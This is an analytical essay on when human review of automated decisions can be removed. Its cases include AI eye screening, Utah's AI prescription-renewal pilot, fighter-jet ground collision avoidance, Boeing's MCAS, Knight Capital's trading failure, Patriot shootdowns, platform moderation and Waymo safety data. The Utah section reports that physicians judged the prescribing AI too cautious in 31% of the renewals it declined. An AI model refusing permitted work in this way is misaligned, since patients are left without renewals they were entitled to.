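### Eye screening without an eye doctor

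Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which doctors can often prevent if they find the damage early. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The software IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets primary care clinics do this screening themselves. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either reports whether the photographs show more than mild disease or rejects them as too poor to use. No doctor reads the photographs before the patient gets the result.

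Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software on 900 people at ten clinics. For 819 of them, the researchers could fully compare its results with those of experts at a specialist reading centre, who graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The software caught 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of sick patients caught) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% discussed beforehand with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the software had been wrong about every patient without an expert grading, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target. It caught all 16 patients with the most advanced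 form of the disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

The FDA authorised the system in 2018, the first time it had let an AI make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. Europe has since approved ChestLink, which writes reports on normal chest X-rays by itself (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*).

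The software's accuracy alone does not justify removing the reviewer, because it was wrong about 90 of the 819 patients (11%) and the illustrative reviewer above would cut that to 8.6%. But an eye doctor examines everyone the software refers, so a person still catches the false alarms. Nobody checks the patients with a clear result, and 25 of those 581 (4.3%) had disease. Everyone with a clear result should be tested again within a year. The trial deliberately included extra high-risk patients, so the share with missed disease would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic.

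The stronger argument for removing the reviewer is that the realistic alternative is often no examination. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either the AI test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor, with an explanation of why the exam mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group completed the test, while 22% of the referral group had an eye exam within six months. Of the 25 patients with abnormal results, 16 then saw an eye doctor. If waiting for a reviewer meant that most patients went untested, a slight improvement in each result would not justify the wait.

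The maker also agreed to answer for the machine's mistakes. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who created the system, argues that primary care doctors who use it are outsourcing the decision and should not be liable for its performance. Robeznieks, in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, reports that Abràmoff's company took this position early and that the American Medical Association later adopted it. Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, make the creator's liability part of their definition of autonomous medical AI. However, *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* describes Abràmoff's position as covering harm only when clinics use the device properly and for its approved purpose. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement "innovative but exceptional",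 so patients can't assume that other makers offer it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients answer questions online, and the AI checks their prescription history and either sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, and the list excludes injectables and drugs for pain or ADHD. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy rules. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the company also bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

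Physicians reviewed the AI's work in the first phase of the pilot, although many reports called the pilot autonomous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still doing so seven months after the launch. In the second phase, Doctronic plans to check a 10% sample of cases. If those checks happen only after the drugs have gone out, the AI will approve each renewal without a human involved in the decision.

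In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases they saw. If the second physicians were right, the first had raised about two needless objections for every good one. Review would then add errors, but most of them would be short delays, which are far less serious than sending someone a harmful drug. On these figures, and without counting the physicians' time, review is worthwhile if an unsafe renewal is more than about twice as bad as a needless delay.

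The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of those. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a needless appointment, but it could also approve more unsafe renewals, and the published results would no longer describe the system in use.

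These results measure agreement between the AI and doctors who work for the company, not what happened to patients. The second physicians also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it should have asked. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raised this problem in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. He said that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. The American Medical Association similarly warned that an AI might miss subtle signs, and that people with addictions might try to trick it. Utah has since started an independent review.

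In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying it had learned of it only after the launch. The state refused, but set up a working group with the board and later dropped two drugs. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah went further in October, letting an app from Nolla Health choose and prescribe acne creams and gels under a clinician's name. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they are sent. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

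### What the formula leaves out

A machine can repeat the same error in every similar case, while the errors of many doctors are more scattered. The formula gives the same weight to 100 unrelated errors and one error repeated 100 times, but the repeated error is easier to find. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it each time, the chance of noticing it at least once in nine occurrences is 96%, and the organisation can then fix the machine. If the reviewer checks only 10% of cases, as Utah plans, it takes 99 occurrences to reach 95%. Sampling can therefore replace full review when errors do little harm and cases arrive quickly. It works less well for rare, severe errors, and neither sampling nor full review works if the reviewer can't recognise the errors the machine makes.

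An error rate measured in one place does not necessarily hold in another. Pinto and colleagues cite a comparison of seven eye-screening algorithms already in clinical use, whose sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested an AI at a public clinic in India and found that it caught only 26.5% of cases of macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A clinic that relied on the maker's figures would not have known it was missing so many cases. Removing the reviewer can also let such errors go unnoticed because, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out, the system loses the clinician's continual feedback.

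An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the machine makes far more errors. Suppose a machine's overall error rate is 2%, with a rate of 1% for nine-tenths of patients and 11% for the remaining tenth. The illustrative reviewer would raise the majority's error rate from 1% to 1.7% but cut the minority's from 11% to 8.6%. Removing the reviewer for everyone would therefore lower the average error rate but raise the minority's.

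In the eye-screening trial, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race, ethnicity or sex on accuracy, but Black patients made up 28% of those with results the researchers could analyse and 47% of those without. The researchers reported no significant difference by race, but a gap that large deserves further study. Wolf and colleagues note that pigment in the retina could bias this kind of system.

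Finally, the formula covers one decision at a time and leaves out the effect on the people who no longer make it. If the machine fails after five years, the clinic may have nobody who has read a retinal photograph recently. Automation may also free specialists for harder work, as Abràmoff hopes, but a hospital that relies on them as a fallback has to have some of them keep reading photographs.

### When removing the reviewer is defensible

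The formula and its gaps suggest five conditions for removing the reviewer. They concern only the quality of the decisions, so meeting them won't satisfy people who object to automated decisions however accurate the machine is.

- The machine does better alone than with the reviewer, counting the severity of errors as well as their number. Someone has to measure this on the people the machine will serve, and separately for each group. If no reviewer is available, the fair comparison is with what people would otherwise get, which for many patients with diabetes is no eye examination. Utah's figures for agreement with doctors do not yet meet this condition.
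- The task is bounded, so that testers can cover most of what the machine will meet and it can refuse the rest. Eye screening comes close, with one kind of photograph and three possible results. Renewing a familiar prescription is also fairly narrow, but patients can mention anything.
- People can reverse the harm, or it is small. A patient can stop using an acne cream that irritates the skin. Missed eye disease is more serious, but repeat tests may catch it before the patient loses any sight.
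- Someone keeps monitoring the machine's decisions, including those that nobody complained about. A clinic that checks only referrals will find false alarms but never missed disease. Monitoring also has to start afresh when the company changes the system.
- Someone has the authority and the means to stop the machine, and people can take over its work. They also need records that identify everyone affected by an error. Switching off a renewal service does little good if its patients then run out of medicine.

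The more harm an error could do, the more evidence is needed before removing the human reviewer. In Utah, according to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians were to check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs before the AI handled that class alone. Even if they found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, physicians would have to check about 3,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one.

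An organisation can also use a human reviewer for only some cases. Suppose the machine with the 2% error rate can identify a tenth of cases in which its error rate is 11%. Reviewing only those cases lowers the overall error rate to about 1.8%, compared with 2% with no review and 2.38% if the same reviewer checks everything. This works only if the machine can identify the cases it is more likely to get wrong, and Wu and colleagues warn that current medical models cannot do so reliably.

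## Decisions too fast or too many for human approval

Some decisions leave no time for human approval. If a fighter jet is two seconds from hitting a mountain, nobody can usefully approve a climb, so engineers conclude that the machine has to act by itself. That conclusion depends on three conditions. The time available must be shorter than a person needs to notice the problem, decide and act. Doing nothing must be worse than letting the machine act, counting the times it acts by mistake. The designers must have worked out in advance which situations call for action and what the machine should do in them. People have cited speed to defend such systems in aircraft, stock markets and missile batteries, but not all of those systems meet all three conditions.

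### A jet that takes control from its pilot

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Warnings did not solve the problem. Mark Skoog, who led NASA's work on the problem, says in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that F-16s carried as many as six terrain warning systems, but that pilots switched them off or ignored them after one or two false alarms. A warning is also useless to a pilot who has passed out in a tight turn. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), such a pilot is incapacitated for about 28 seconds.

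The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in late 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take in an emergency climb and compares it with a stored terrain map. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain. It rolls the jet upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and hands back control once the jet is sure to clear the ground. Plane & Pilot reports that this usually takes a second or less. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

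*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the engineers chose when the system should take over from the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers set the system to take over 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An aware pilot would already have pulled up by then. A pilot who hasn't is probably unconscious or has not seen the danger, so the system is unlikely to be overriding a real decision. Skoog recalls that pilots accepted this reasoning and told him, "Take me out of the loop."

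In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover, but could do nothing else. The jet's automatic recovery system took over at about the time of the third call and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

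The designers of the ground collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not act if a part it relies on has failed, or during landing or aerial refuelling. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that a system acting on bad readings could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. Acting is better than doing nothing only if the danger is real, so the designers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes in order to avoid causing any.

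They could also specify the task unusually well. The F-16 version has a single recovery manoeuvre, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that it uses no machine learning. Several years before the system entered service, Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009) counted more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in 22 years of development.

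Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Counting saves means judging what would otherwise have happened, which is not always clear. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force counts three saves in F-22s and Lockheed Martin only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help. Crash counts do not depend on such judgements, and the FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system had no crashes of the kind it is meant to prevent in more than eight years.

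These results may not carry over to other aircraft. Slower planes can't climb as steeply as a fighter, so their systems need to choose among at least three manoeuvres. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification Roadmap*, describe 53 test flights of a version for light aircraft. The system rarely activated unnecessarily, but its software showed critical deficiencies during the tests.

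### The Boeing 737 MAX

In September 2018, a Boeing spokesperson told Aviation Today (2018) that the company saw no benefit in putting automatic ground avoidance on airliners. He said Boeing's philosophy was for pilots "to remain in full control" when pulling up to avoid terrain. The 737 MAX was already carrying passengers with software that could push its nose down without the pilots' agreement, and Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual.

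Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose rose too steeply. MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors and lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight set it off repeatedly. The pilots kept pulling the nose up until they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing then told airlines how to respond to a false activation, but on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

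MCAS fails all three parts of the argument from speed. Lowering a nose that is too high is a routine task that pilots have time to do. Acting on a false reading was far worse than doing nothing. The designers relied on the crew to deal with a single bad sensor instead of making the software safe against one. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds, although it had not told them that MCAS existed.

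Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and stay off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never too strongly for the pilots to pull the nose back up. The F-16's designers had followed the same do-no-harm principle from the start.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The failure began when a technician updated only seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, according to the US market regulator's order in the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

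The missed server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a flag that switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and had not tested the function again, so the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

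That is about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to approve. Even a clerk with unlimited time might have approved them, because most would have looked like normal orders and the error was in how many there were. But 45 minutes was enough time to switch the system off. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up when the market opened. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, so its engineers tried to fix the system while it kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those as well. The speed of trading justifies removing human approval of each order, but there should still be someone who can stop the system.

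Knight also missed chances to prevent the loss before the market opened. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple check by a second technician could have caught the missed server.

A limit enforced by computer could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that blocked orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If these had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

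Regulators and exchanges now rely on three kinds of automatic control:

- **Pre-trade limits** block an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset credit or capital limits, or that looked like duplicates. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that the Knight case was the first in which the SEC enforced the rule, and that the firm paid $12 million.
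- **Kill switches** cancel a firm's outstanding orders and stop it sending new ones. American exchanges introduced more of them after the Knight failure, and since 2018 the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one.
- **Circuit breakers** pause trading for everyone. Under thresholds that US regulators tightened in 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in a single stock for at least five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent range.

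People choose the limits for these controls in advance, and computers enforce them as fast as the market trades, so no one has to approve a trade. A limit on losses or positions also works even when no one knows what has gone wrong. Ten months before the 2012 failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded using leftover test data. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

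Automatic stops can also do harm. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two of its first four days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Speed is a strong reason not to require human approval for weapons that shoot down missiles at close range. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers its last two kilometres in under seven seconds, which leaves the operator of a gun such as C-RAM almost no time to judge the target. According to Armed Forces Journal, many missiles arriving together can also overwhelm human operators, which is why the Army's Patriot system and the Navy's Aegis have fully automatic modes.

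Patriot crews may have more time, because the system also defends a wide area against missiles fired from far away. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of three to seven minutes for two types of Iraqi missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

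The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK government's summary of its inquiry. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A minute is longer than human reaction time, and in this case doing nothing would have saved two lives. A person decided to fire, but the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, as though there was no time to question it.

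The American and British investigations differed in emphasis. US Central Command said that the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the transponder as one of several contributory factors considered by the British inquiry, including the software's classification criteria, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training. Another was "autonomous" operation, by which the inquiry meant that the battery was working without links to the wider air defence network, not that the software fired by itself.

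The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. It said this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. The designers had not planned for so many friendly aircraft, and an error on only one flight in 20,000 would produce about two false targets alongside the nine real ones.

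The decision to fire also depends on what the crew is protecting. The MIT slides suggest that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average when the chance that the target is a missile is above 0.2%. But a missile that homes in on radar threatens the battery itself. If only ten soldiers are at risk, the chance has to be above about 17%, a difference the crew ignores if it always fires early.

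Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Army tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. The crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly system. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, who largely did what the Army had taught them.

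An Army briefing recommended running the Patriot manually (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003), and the Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control. More control would help only if operators knew when to doubt the software, and in 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found that training did not prepare them for complex engagements. Manual control could also fail against heavy missile attacks, which require the Patriot's automatic mode, so commanders must be able to switch modes as conditions change. The argument from speed is weaker for offensive weapons, because their users can more often choose when to attack.

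### Too many posts to approve

Recommendation engines run without human approval mainly because they make too many decisions for people to review. Suppose a service shows 100 items a day to each of a billion people. Reviewing each item for one second would take about 3.5 million people working eight hours a day without a break.

Approving uploads would take far fewer people. At 500 hours of new video a minute, a rate YouTube has reported, about 90,000 people could watch everything in eight-hour shifts. This would be very expensive but possible, so when a platform says it has too many videos to review, the limit is partly what it is willing to pay. Another objection is that approving every upload would make the platform a censor of everything its users say.

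People can still control these systems by choosing what the software maximises. A feed that maximises viewing time will rank posts differently from one that maximises how satisfied people say they are afterwards, and a single change to this objective affects billions of rankings. People can also audit the results and let users appeal individual decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act uses both.

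Under the Act, a platform may remove a post automatically, but it must give the user its reasons and say whether it used automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, unless the platform is small enough to be exempt. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. The Act therefore requires human involvement only when someone objects, since no one can approve every removal, but it is less clear how much involvement is enough.

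Appeals correct only the mistakes that people complain about. Suppose a filter removes a million posts and is wrong about 2% of them, or 20,000. If a tenth of those mistakes are appealed, even perfect reviewers will leave 18,000 in place. An auditor who checks 1,000 removals chosen at random can estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point, and the sample does not have to grow with the number of removals.

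The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Most must send their reasons for each removal to a public database run by the European Commission. The database records whether they used automation to find the post and to decide what to do with it. The platforms supply this information themselves, and it can show how much they automate but not whether the decisions were right.

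### Harm from many small decisions

Checking individual posts will miss some of the harm that recommendation engines do, because a sad post that is harmless or even comforting by itself may do harm as one of hundreds. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died by suicide in 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In 2022 the coroner found that online content had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way. He said that algorithms had led to periods of binge viewing, partly of material she had not asked for. He also thought some of the posts should not have been available to a child at all, so better moderation of single posts might have helped.

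Discrimination can also be invisible in any single decision. Suppose a website shows its best-paid job advertisement to 50% of men and 40% of women with the same qualifications. A woman who doesn't see it can't tell whether she was treated unfairly, because half of the men didn't see it either. A reviewer approving each page separately would find nothing wrong, but an auditor comparing 10,000 men with 10,000 women would easily see the difference.

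The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess such risks, including those from their recommendation systems, at least once a year and to reduce them. These platforms must also pay for an independent annual audit and offer a feed not based on profiling the user. The company carries out the risk assessment and chooses the auditor, so outsiders need access to its data to check the results. The Act gives approved researchers a right to request that access.

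## Driverless cars and the case from measured safety

Human drivers injure and kill people in large numbers, often because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If a car that drives itself crashes less often on the same roads, keeping a person at the wheel leads to more deaths, and anyone who wants to keep the driver needs a reason other than safety. This is the best-measured case for removing the human, because crashes are easier to count than bad recommendations and American companies have to report them. Nearly all the evidence concerns one company, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet.

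### How IIHS counted the crashes

In July 2026 IIHS, which car insurers fund, published the main study of Waymo's driverless cars done outside the company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Crash records for driverless cars and human drivers count different things. Until 2025, a federal order required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report far less, and more than half of American crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had about 7.4 reported incidents on public roads per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers, so the raw figures make Waymo's cars look nearly twice as dangerous.

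The researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a person would have reported. They merged 1,692 records from all companies into 977 separate incidents and dropped 241 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, took place while a human was driving, or had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. This left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver.

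The driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

The filter depends on judgement, but that judgement would have to be very poor to reverse the result. At the human crash rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. The researchers rejected 308 reports about its driverless cars, and they would have to have been wrong about 139 of them for the two rates to be equal. Across all companies, 16% of the rejected reports mentioned the police. If the same share of Waymo's rejected reports belonged in the count, its crash rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

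| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin's figure means little because Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. San Francisco's smaller difference comes mostly from minor crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate there was 76% lower than the human rate, close to the reductions of 77% in Los Angeles and 81% in Phoenix.

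### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent. None of the 11 crash types they studied was significantly more common than the human benchmark. But these are largely the same miles that IIHS studied, and both teams relied on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports, so the two analyses provide weaker support than they would if they used separate sets of data.

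Waymo (2026) has since reported that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer causing any injury, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. By June, according to Waymo's safety data page, the total was 271.3 million miles and the reduction in serious crashes was 95%. That works out at about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

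With so few cases, classifying even a few differently can change the result. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and excludes cases where it cannot get the report. If five of those excluded cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86%. The crash lists are public, so outsiders can check the counts.

All these figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. It found only four where fault seemed mixed or unclear, though it relied on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

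### Which human drivers?

Both studies compare driverless cars' crash rate with that of everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Both leave out freeways. Waymo also raises the human injury figures because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes.

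These adjustments are reasonable but have a large effect. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The percentage depends heavily on the analyst's choices, although every version so far favours Waymo.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car without modern safety equipment, so the comparison partly measures the effect of automatic braking. Waymo cites a study it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study covered insurance claims over 25 million miles and used cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as a second benchmark. Compared with these newer cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims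 and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer equipment seems to explain little of the difference.

Waymo would compare less favorably with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should care about the drivers they would replace, including drunk ones, while a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi should care about taxi drivers. Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxi drivers.

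The cars also drive many miles with nobody inside. IIHS found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. Empty driving also adds traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, a car would drive two miles for every mile it carried a passenger, and the reduction in injury crashes per passenger mile would be 64% instead of 82%. The difference between those two figures would be smaller in a comparison with taxis, which also drive empty.

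### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. On the roads that IIHS studied, human drivers had about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. With such small numbers, the result may depend on which deaths are counted. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

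The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but it does not show how many fewer deaths there are. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but Waymo ran the simulation itself and tested crashes that humans had caused, not new ones that the software might cause.

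### Other companies and new software

One company's safety record is weak evidence of another's safety. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage in a usable form. Understanding AI reports that Tesla redacts most of the important information in its crash reports.

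In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Two years later, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stopped on it for more than eight minutes. Pulling over or staying still is often the safest response to a crash, but neither car responded correctly to a person trapped underneath.

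Waymo's record may not carry over to its next software release or to a new place. Its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, and the cities in its data have little snow. The published totals also combine results from old and new software. If a bad update doubled the rate of injury crashes over the latest 50 million of its 271 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 79%. Regulators therefore need recent figures as well as totals.

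### The problem with partial automation

Letting the car drive while a person watches has its own risks, even if it may seem safer than full automation. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising a level 2 system can wear down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Bainbridge described the same problems in industrial plants, but a driver may have only a second or two to take over. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a test driver on board to take over in such a moment.

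A level 4 car avoids the handover, so its designers cannot rely on the person inside to handle the hardest moments. Removing the driver from a level 2 car would not necessarily make it safer, because its software still needs the driver to handle some situations. A company developing a driverless car therefore needs supervisors during testing, even if they are unreliable, until the car can drive without them.

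The crash data do not yet show how large this advantage is. Of Waymo's 89 crashes that a person might have reported, 25 happened with supervision, but Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation. IIHS therefore could not compare crash rates for the same software with and without a supervisor, which would be the most direct test.

### The school bus in Austin

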